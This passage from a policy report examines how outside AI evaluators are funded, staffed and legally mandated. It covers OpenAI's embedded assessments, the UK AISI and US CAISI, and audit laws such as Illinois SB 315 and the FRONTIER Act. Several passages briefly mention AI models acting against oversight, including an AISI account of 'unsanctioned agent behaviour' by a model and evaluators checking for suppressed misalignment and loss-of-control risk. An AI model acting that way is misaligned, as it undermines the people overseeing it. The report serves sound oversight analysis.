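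Apollo had little leverage once it had signed. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment that is useful only within a particular relationship and the other side can then ask for better terms. Suppose OpenAI narrows a four-month project after the first month. The evaluator still owes six people three months of salary, or $600,000, whether or not they stay on the project. With no other work ready, it is better off doing even a narrow study than sending everyone home. It could credibly threaten to leave if another developer were waiting for the same team.

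Even a principled evaluator will find it hard to refuse bad terms if it has turned away other work to free six people for OpenAI.

Apollo's agreement did leave it one bargaining tool, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". That right costs nothing to maintain when demand is low, and OpenAI would look bad if Apollo wrote in its final report that it couldn't answer the main questions. But complaining in public can also make a developer less willing to renew the agreement, and Chen's irritation shows how quickly relations can worsen.

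### Altman's pledge and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI's critics judge the pilots against Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches its team, unless OpenAI approved that employee in advance.

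Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and has set different terms for each evaluator. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* calls for analysis of a developer's internal incidents and of whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, and one large training run can provide only part of that.

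The assessments' terms can reasonably differ, because someone checking a set of tests needs less access than someone investigating an incident. A more damaging criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. Checking such commitments was the main reason Amodei gave for embedding evaluators.

OpenAI responds that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, argued that OpenAI is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools. All of this may be true, and a pilot is a reasonable way to start, but deep access to selected systems is less than the employee-like access Altman promised.

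The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, all see the pilots as a retreat from that pledge. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He had asked colleagues why this needed negotiating at all when Altman had already promised much more.

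OpenAI maintains that the three mishandled sensitive information. A research executive wrote to staff on 7 October that the company does not fire employees for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

The researchers replied in an open letter on 8 October, saying that they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside communication with board members and senior executives. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also denied leaking information to the press and said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email. They urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning its promise to embed outside evaluators. Wang later wrote that OpenAI's leaders were telling staff they strongly agreed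 with the letter.

OpenAI signed with outside evaluators five weeks later, so the researchers' worst fear didn't come true. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the dismissals, since that depends on internal rules and messages. But an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts will probably be careful about what they tell Apollo, even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases. Apollo's six people might then spend weeks looking for something that a frank engineer could have shown them in an afternoon.

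### Does evaluation mainly help the developers?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence argue that better contracts would not solve the main problem, because evaluations protect the public only if somebody has to act on the results. Without a law that stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model, the developer can release it even after an evaluator reports the danger.

They also object to where the burden of proof falls. Many leading researchers have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so on this view developers should have to show that their work is safe before they continue. In practice, evaluation lets developers continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Finding no danger doesn't reverse this burden, because evaluators' tests can't establish that a model is safe.

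Donors and taxpayers pay for testing that developers would otherwise have to buy or do without, and the developers can advertise the partnership. OpenAI's pilots fit this description fairly well. Transluce's donors cover its salaries, and OpenAI counts the assessments towards its commitments under the White House accord. Evaluators have further reasons to be tactful, because they need access and have social ties to developers' staff. The campaigners say evaluation takes talented people and philanthropic money that could go into the fight for binding rules.

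The strongest reply is that lawmakers find it easier to require a test that someone already knows how to run. A legislature could create an agency to invent methods for examining training runs or testing safeguards, but that would take more political will, and the agency might spend years on procedure. Voluntary work trains evaluators and exposes weak points in an agreement before a law depends on them. For instance, Apollo's dispute with OpenAI shows that a useful legal duty would have to specify which models and which parts of training the evaluator can examine.

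Events in 2026 also suggest that outside evaluation can make a difference. SecureBio found a weak safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI fixed it before launch, although no law required it to. METR's report on Anthropic has raised concern about AI systems that build their successors. Some people in the field are now calling for regulation of the practice, and the report seems to have helped their campaign.

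The campaigners' case is stronger where voluntary assessment replaces rules. NPR reported that the White House accord signalled no regulation was coming for now. If OpenAI can satisfy the accord with a few short pilots whose scope it controls, it has less reason to accept a law that would take that control away.

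## The UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI: evaluators on the public payroll

Taxpayers fund the staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither body depends on contracts from developers. Each should therefore be able to keep its specialists when developers want less testing, and to publish whatever they find. AISI mostly did so in 2026, but CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its results that year, even though demand for outside testing was higher than ever.

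### Budgets, staff and legal powers

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI, according to an April letter by U.S. House members (2026). CAISI had received the same $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI is also borrowing $10 million from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

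AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, or $88 million, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. The British government granted it £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at that rate. Published comparisons of the two bodies' funding differ mainly in whether they count the American loan. Transformer counts it and puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) leaves it out and puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's.

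AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British science and technology ministry. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* gives a figure of "roughly 100 employees", which probably covers only the technical staff, since AISI's website also lists policy, operations and strategy teams. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would leave CAISI with a few dozen people. That fits CAISI's budget, since at an illustrative $400,000 per specialist, $10 million pays for 25 people and $15 million for 37.

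Neither government pays what developers do. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, and the ceiling on most American federal salaries was $195,200. METR has offered up to $503,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". If these tours last two years and specialists need four months to become fully useful, a sixth of the payroll goes to people still learning the job.

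Some people accept lower pay for unusual work. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Government evaluators can also work with intelligence agencies, as AISI does. This lets them compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons that a nonprofit would never see.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million borrowed |
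| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Highest ordinary pay, 2025 | About £145,000 ($193,000) | $195,200 |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Publishes its test results | Yes | Not since June 2026 |

Both bodies test models by agreement with the developers. A draft US bill would have CAISI license private auditors, but for now neither developers nor other federal agencies are legally required to act on its findings. AISI has no regulatory powers either, though Transformer judges it more influential within its own government than CAISI is. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

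### Research between releases

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the network in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer, had never succeeded.

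The result has limits. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the versions AISI tested lacked the public models' safeguards against hacking, and that a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Breaking into the network from outside might have been harder. The jump from no successes to 23 out of 23 in about five months is still alarming, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

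No developer would probably have paid for this work. If ten people spent those five months on the network at $400,000 a year each (both figures are illustrative), it cost about $1.7 million before the first test. An evaluator selling single assessments would have to spread that cost over many customers, but the test may already be too easy for the next model. Much of the benefit also goes to British companies that now know to repair old systems, and OpenAI didn't book the test for their benefit.

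Building such tests suits a team with an uneven workload, because the team can pause the work when a new model arrives and resume it after the launch. AISI's other work of this kind includes a report on trends in AI capabilities, published at the end of 2025 and based on two years of its own tests, and the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. The project had £27 million for about 60 research efforts by February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

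OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are among that project's backers, so AISI is not entirely free of developers' money. The conflict of interest is fairly mild because the money goes to outside researchers, not AISI's testers. But if a developer withdrew in anger, AISI would have to find another backer or fund fewer researchers.

Even with evaluators on the public payroll, three launches at once can overload AISI's biologists while its hacking specialists have time to spare. But a government can choose to employ enough people for the busiest months and give them useful research the rest of the time. It has to make that choice again each year, and the finance ministry may see a team that spends half its time on research as a possible saving.

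### Directors, names and money in Washington

Both governments renamed their AI Safety Institutes in 2025. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, and in June the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) announced a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. It kept the job of looking for national security risks, such as AI systems that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and also took on assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against foreign regulation.

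CAISI has an awkward mandate because it evaluates the industry's models and also speaks for the industry abroad. The change of name did not itself reduce its capacity, and its appropriation stayed at $10 million. Turnover among its directors did more damage. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he became director. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, it had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Since then the director of NIST has run CAISI as well as NIST. The Associated Press mentions other departures without giving a number, so it is hard to tell how much testing capacity CAISI lost with them.

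Burns's removal also narrowed the choice of successors. A candidate who used to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google now has to wonder whether they would lose the job within a week because of their former employer.

In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked about reports of the order in a letter to two White House officials that month. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. The government had meanwhile renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some people hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money and prominence, but critics fear that officials will soften or bury its findings to please the industry.

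CAISI's expertise seems to have survived better than its public role. Transformer's sources said in the summer that it was still testing models, and it employed some of Washington's strongest technical people, including METR's early patron Paul Christiano. It had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models a few days before the government decided in June to restrict their export, but it played only a marginal part in that decision. Secret results can still help officials and developers, but the public, other evaluators and foreign governments can't use them or check whether CAISI is doing its job well.

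Several members of Congress want to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would do so and raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. IFP, a think tank, estimated that the tasks the government has already given CAISI would cost up to $84 million, including computing.

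A law establishing CAISI would make it harder to abolish but would not guarantee it enough money, since Congress votes on spending every year. A sudden budget increase would also take time to become useful, because CAISI would have to hire people. If it received $84 million and spent half on specialists at $400,000 each, it could employ about 105 people, about 70 more than it has room for now. METR, which pays far better, added fewer than 20 people between April and October 2026.

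AISI has had stronger political support so far. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and it has survived Labour's 2024 victory and Labour's own change of leader. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment. In October his government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover nearly two years of spending at the earlier rate.

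The promise came after a series of incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so British public money followed public alarm, much as grants do. Some of the money may also make specialists more expensive to hire. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, which will presumably compete with AISI and SecureBio for biologists.

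### Scale AI as a government tester

In February 2025 the US institute tried to add capacity without adding staff by authorising Scale AI as its first outside tester of models. Scale supplied developers with training data and also tested their models. A developer could volunteer a model for testing against criteria that Scale and the institute were to write together, and could then choose whether to share the results with the government.

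This was attractive in theory because Scale, like Accenture, had other business that could pay for its testers in quiet months. But the authorisation did not oblige the government to commission a minimum number of tests or any developer to volunteer for them, so Scale had no particular reason to keep staff free to do them.

Neither side appears to have published any assessment from the arrangement, and it is unclear whether any developer used it. Four months after the announcement, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI work. OpenAI and Google would then have had reason not to give an unreleased model to a company partly owned by a competitor. The US institute got its new name and mission in the same month, so its plans for outside testers may have changed even without the Meta deal.

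A government that relies on a contractor can protect itself against part of this. The contract could end automatically if a developer buys a large stake in the contractor, and the government could approve at least two contractors so that testing continues if it loses one. It would also need to pay them enough to make the work worthwhile in a year when no developers volunteer.

### When developers withhold a model

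AISI depends on developers for access to models, though not for income. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and Fable before release.

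Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had reportedly let American organisations test the model. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to AISI in the same week, but by 25 September AISI's access to OpenAI's next models was also in doubt. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

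British officials suspected that American protectionism was behind Anthropic's refusal. The White House's request also covered OpenAI, which makes that explanation likelier than punishment for AISI's account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, published not long before the refusal. Anthropic had not explained its decision when IT Pro asked. Outsiders can't easily tell a political refusal from a commercial one, so AISI's experience would still worry any evaluator thinking of publishing unfavourable findings.

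The interruption was fairly short. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Six weeks without work would have cost a commercial evaluator with 20 idle testers about $920,000 at the usual illustrative rate. AISI's staff kept their salaries and had other tests to build, and the team was still in place when access to the models resumed.

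A British law requiring access would help only to a limited extent. Parliament could ban a company from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but it couldn't easily force an American company to share a model that the White House wanted to keep in the United States. British businesses would then have to do without a product that their competitors could use, which would make it politically hard for a government to keep the ban in place for long.

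Public evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them at any time. CAISI has evaluated several foreign open-weight models. Open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones, so testing them can't replace pre-release testing, but it gives specialists work when developers won't cooperate.

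Governments also have commercial interests. Britain is investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI, including £500 million to go directly into British AI companies. This matters little while AISI mostly tests American models. But if one of those British companies started to build a leading model, AISI would be testing a company partly owned by the British government.

### Vaccine factories paid to be ready

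The United States has already tried to keep specialised capacity ready for an emergency, but it spent heavily on buildings and very little on using them. In the 2009 flu pandemic, vaccines arrived only after the virus had spread widely, so in 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) contracted with three sites to make vaccines and other emergency medicines: Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Texas A&M University, and a factory in North Carolina that later belonged to CSL Seqirus. The first contracts for these sites and a related packaging network came to nearly $440 million, according to *National Preparedness* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

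The contracts called for at least 50 million finished doses within four months of a flu pandemic. In normal times the sites were to help other companies develop and make medicines, which would bring in money and keep the staff in practice. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains why this failed. Officials estimated that it took $30 million to $60 million a year to keep one facility ready, or $90 million to $180 million for all three. Before Covid-19 the government was spending about $4 million a year on work orders for the three combined, less than 5% of what readiness cost.

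Outside customers did not make up the difference. Manufacturers worried that the government would push them out of the factories in an emergency, and the sites had no record of making approved products. A bank would be similarly reluctant to take on testers whom their consultancy could recall. In 2018 a government review found that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. The North Carolina site left the programme that year without having received any work orders.

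GAO distinguishes capacity, meaning buildings and equipment, from capability, meaning skilled workers, materials and quality controls. The sites had plenty of capacity. Officials said that staff had not learned to produce reliably at full scale by making small batches for clinical trials, and one site had been unable to fill all its posts. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the government paid more than $750 million to reserve space at the two remaining sites, which then had to set up quality systems that a busy factory would already have had.

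Emergent's share of that money was $506 million, which would have kept one factory ready for eight to 17 years at $30 million to $60 million a year. In 2021 one vaccine contaminated another at its Baltimore plant. Production stopped from April to July, and in November the government and Emergent agreed to end the contract. A House investigation concluded in 2022 that quality failures at Emergent had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. Emergent BioSolutions' *Emergent and HHS Agree to End CIADM Arrangement* calls the original programme a logical and innovative idea, and contrasts it with its later execution and funding. Emergent had an interest in taking this view after contaminating a vaccine, but GAO's figures partly support it.

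Officials' audits and visits were narrower and less frequent when there were no orders, because they found it hard to judge a site that wasn't making anything. The programme's finances also discouraged frank inspection. HHS avoided formally declaring the sites ready to provide services, because it would then have owed them fees it had no money to pay.

Unlike the vaccine sites, AI evaluators have no production line to contaminate, and their staff can practise on public models without risking anyone's health. But a team that spends its quiet months on short question-and-answer tests may be as poorly prepared for a full investigation of an AI agent as those sites were for full-scale production. Funders of reserve capacity should therefore pay for exercises too.

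In one exercise, the team could have ten days to test an unfamiliar model with hidden faults, with no advance warning. In the earlier example of a 12-person evaluator, a full evaluation takes 160 of the 2,640 person-days available each year. Two full exercises would take 320, or about 12% of the staff's time, and cost roughly $580,000. The evaluator could postpone one if a real model arrived. Exercises would also expose mistakes like the setup error in Zero Energy. AISI can correct that error in the next version of its test, but might not have had time to do so during a four-day assessment before a launch.

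Someone outside the evaluator, preferably not the agency that pays for the reserve, should plant the faults and count how many the team finds. An agency short of money has a reason to avoid finding out whether the team is ready. In the American government, GAO could do it. GAO had asked HHS to plan for these risks in the vaccine programme's successor, and closed that recommendation after HHS supplied a risk-management document in September 2025. But better planning won't keep a factory ready without regular orders, and the successor had no dedicated funding when GAO reported in 2023.

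## Illinois SB 315, California SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act: demand and licences created by law

A law can create the steady demand that the vaccine factories lacked. If every large developer has to buy an audit each year, evaluators know roughly how much work is coming and can hire in advance. Illinois has passed such a law, and a bill in Congress would go further. California and Connecticut have chosen instead to approve evaluators without requiring developers to use them.

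An evaluator with this kind of state approval is called an independent verification organisation (IVO). In the IVO model, the government sets safety outcomes and licensed experts check whether companies achieve them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University said that companies volunteer for verification because it benefits them in some way, in a statement released by Fathom, which promotes the model.

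### What Illinois requires from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers must retain an independent auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

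Some news reports in September 2026 stated that no American law required outside checks of developers. That was true of the duties then in force, since the Illinois audits were more than a year away and Congress had passed nothing similar. It was also true of embedded evaluators, the main subject of that month's news, because a visiting team can carry out the yearly audit that SB 315 requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the act with similar laws in California and New York and finds that neither state requires independent audits.

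The Illinois audit is fairly narrow. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which include publishing a framework, following it and issuing a report with each new model. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to test a model. An accountancy firm could do much of this with a few hired specialists, because the act requires only experience of "employing or contracting with" people with the technical expertise. The audit itself will therefore do little to keep specialists such as virologists employed between model launches.

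It may create some testing work indirectly. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A company that had promised an outside biology test before every release would have to commission one. But a company can also make a weaker promise that would be hard to break, such as OpenAI's present commitment to work with third parties "when available and feasible".

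The developer also has considerable control over the auditor's work and report. It can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises, which will make audits slower and more expensive. It publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it, after making its own redactions to protect trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify what it removed.

### Voluntary verification in California and Connecticut

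Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to draw up its criteria for designating IVOs. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers the wider group of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer or conduct a covered audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, which addresses Bak-Coleman's hypothetical job offer in the middle of a test. An earlier draft also barred auditors from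 joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The final version dropped that ban, so an auditor could still write a favourable report in the hope of being hired soon after the audit.

Registration could be expensive for small evaluators. California officials estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If fees had to cover $5 million and 25 auditors registered, each would pay $200,000 a year. Accenture could easily afford that, but for a small nonprofit it would be half the cost of a specialist. The agency has not yet set the fee, and the state may well subsidise it.

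Connecticut's HB 5222 creates a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years and that companies that pass can earn a seal of approval. They may also be able to use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases.

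Suppose a company faces a 10% chance each year of a $10 million lawsuit, and verification would raise its chance of winning by five percentage points. The company should then be willing to pay up to $50,000 a year for that benefit (10% of 5% of $10 million). At an illustrative $400,000 a year per specialist and 220 working days, this would cover about 27 days of one person's time. A developer exposed to larger claims would pay more, but California courts may treat an audit only as relevant evidence, which doesn't decide the case. Unless customers or insurers start to insist on verification, the voluntary schemes will probably produce only a few light assessments.

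They could still be useful later, because a legislature that wanted to require assessments would already have a list of approved evaluators and some experience of choosing them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines a mandate with licences. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it and worked on it with Democrat Lori Trahan. It sets two thresholds, both measured over the previous three years. Developers that earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would monitor them continuously and report at least every six months.

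The IVO would have a harder job than the Illinois auditor. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe, including when only the company's own staff use the model. This work requires people who can assess biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so this part of the bill would do much more to keep such specialists employed.

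A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs, a job the sponsors' June draft had given to CAISI. Applicants would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry and submit their methods and staff's qualifications for approval. An IVO would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, which is a strong reason to pay for research between reports.

An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This rule would discourage IVOs from being lenient with paying clients, but an IVO worried about losing its licence might list every weakness it could think of, leaving officials to pick out the serious ones.

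The bill also addresses campaigners' complaint that nobody has to act on an evaluator's findings. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days. For less extreme findings, the IVO would recommend corrective action, and the Under Secretary's regulations would specify when it is mandatory.

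Evaluators can't yet base plans on the bill, which went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill would also stop states from imposing audit duties, and its sponsors name SB 315 as one of the laws they want to block. An evaluator that hires people for the Illinois audits therefore runs some risk that Congress will cancel those audits before they begin, although federal audits would replace most of the work.

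| Measure | Status | Who has to buy a check | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; IVO criteria by 2028, register by 2029 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; four-year pilot | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection |
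| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Large developers yearly; very large ones also every six months | Commerce Department, for IVOs |

### What happens when no evaluator is free

Illinois SB 315 makes no exception for a shortage of auditors, so a developer that can't find one breaks the law. Scarce auditors should therefore be able to raise their prices, and the extra income would help them hire more staff. A developer could also settle for a weak auditor, since no state body has to approve its choice.

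Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to retain an IVO would begin only once the Under Secretary had licensed an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". Very large developers would then have a year to comply. The sponsors have sensibly avoided requiring something nobody can supply, but a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for all of them. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the duty would never begin, so an administration that disliked the law could block it just by processing applications slowly.

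The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in excusing developers. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for makers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories may skip the independent evaluation they promised if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been assessed. They may also skip it if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

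That second exception makes reserve capacity more valuable than the fees it earns. If every good evaluator is busy during the 20 days, the developer can lawfully go ahead without an outside test. If an evaluator has a few people to spare, it can take the job, and the exception no longer applies.

### How much work a mandate would create

Illinois will publish a list of covered developers after they register in 2027, so any count before then is a guess. The working assumption here is eight: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. A reasonably thorough compliance audit is assumed to take six people eight weeks, or 240 person-days, the same as the investigation inside a company in the earlier METR example.

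For the FRONTIER Act, we assume that ten developers are above the lower threshold, because the Act would cover some companies whose revenue is too low for the Illinois law. Six of the ten are also above the higher threshold. Each IVO report takes 480 person-days, twice as many as a compliance audit, because the IVO has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

| Duty | Checks a year | Person-days a year | Full-time staff |
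|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | 8 | 1,920 | 9 |
| FRONTIER Act audits | 10 | 2,400 | 11 |
| FRONTIER Act IVO reports | 12 | 5,760 | 26 |
| FRONTIER Act total | 22 | 8,160 | 37 |

The Illinois audits would thus need about nine people across the whole field. Audits under the federal bill would need 37 people working on nothing else, or about 51 at the 73% utilisation of the earlier 12-person evaluator, which is roughly the size of METR's staff. All these figures are proportional to the length of an audit, which is the least certain assumption.

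Even the small Illinois mandate could pay for most of a reserve. In the SecureBio section's example, an evaluator doubled its staff to 24 to cope with overlapping launches and needed another $4.8 million a year in funding. If it also carried out all eight Illinois audits at cost, about $436,000 each, it would earn $3.5 million and its utilisation would rise from 36% to 73%. A donor or government would then have to cover the remaining $1.3 million.

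This works only if auditors can pause an audit when a launch needs testing, and if the same people can do both jobs. An annual audit is easier to delay by two weeks than a release test. But the narrower the audit, the less it will need the specialists who test releases.

SB 315 takes effect for all existing large developers on the same day and requires each to retain an auditor every year, but it does not set a due date for the report. If all eight wanted their audits in the same eight weeks, the field would need 48 people, who would then have little to do for the rest of the year. If the audits were spread across the six separate eight-week periods in a year of 250 working days, no more than two would overlap and 12 people would be enough. The most useful amendment the legislature could make for evaluators would be to give each developer its own month, at almost no cost to the state.

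The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because the first licence would set one deadline for every very large developer. Six IVO reports in the same eight weeks would take 72 people, compared with an average of 26 over the year.

### Price, choice of auditor and cheap audits

A mandate guarantees work for evaluators as a group, but not for any one of them. Suppose eight developers each choose at random among four equally good auditors. Each auditor would get two audits on average, but would have a 10% chance of getting none (0.75⁸) and an 11% chance of getting four or more. Contracts lasting several years would make the work steadier, but would also give the auditor more to lose by displeasing a client.

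Under Illinois SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids fees that depend on the findings and bars an auditor if either side has a financial interest in the other. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which sells Claude, could audit Anthropic. Developers share the state's cost of administering the act, but each pays for its own audits. Under a pooled fund, a separate body might collect audit fees and choose the auditors.

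The law doesn't set a price or a minimum amount of work either. Auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI. One firm might offer 240 person-days for $436,000, and another might offer 40 for $73,000, mostly spent ticking off documents. Both could plausibly claim to meet the act's requirements. If all eight developers took the cheaper offer, the mandate would support one and a half full-time jobs instead of nine. A weak audit standard would therefore prevent most of the capacity the mandate was supposed to create, as well as making the audits worse.

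Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, worry that evaluation will shrink to streamlined checklists as it becomes lucrative. Brundage and colleagues share this fear and propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Illinois has no such body. Its main sanction is a fine on the developer of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a developer that buys a poor audit may not have committed a violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued.

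### Europe's shortage of medical device inspectors

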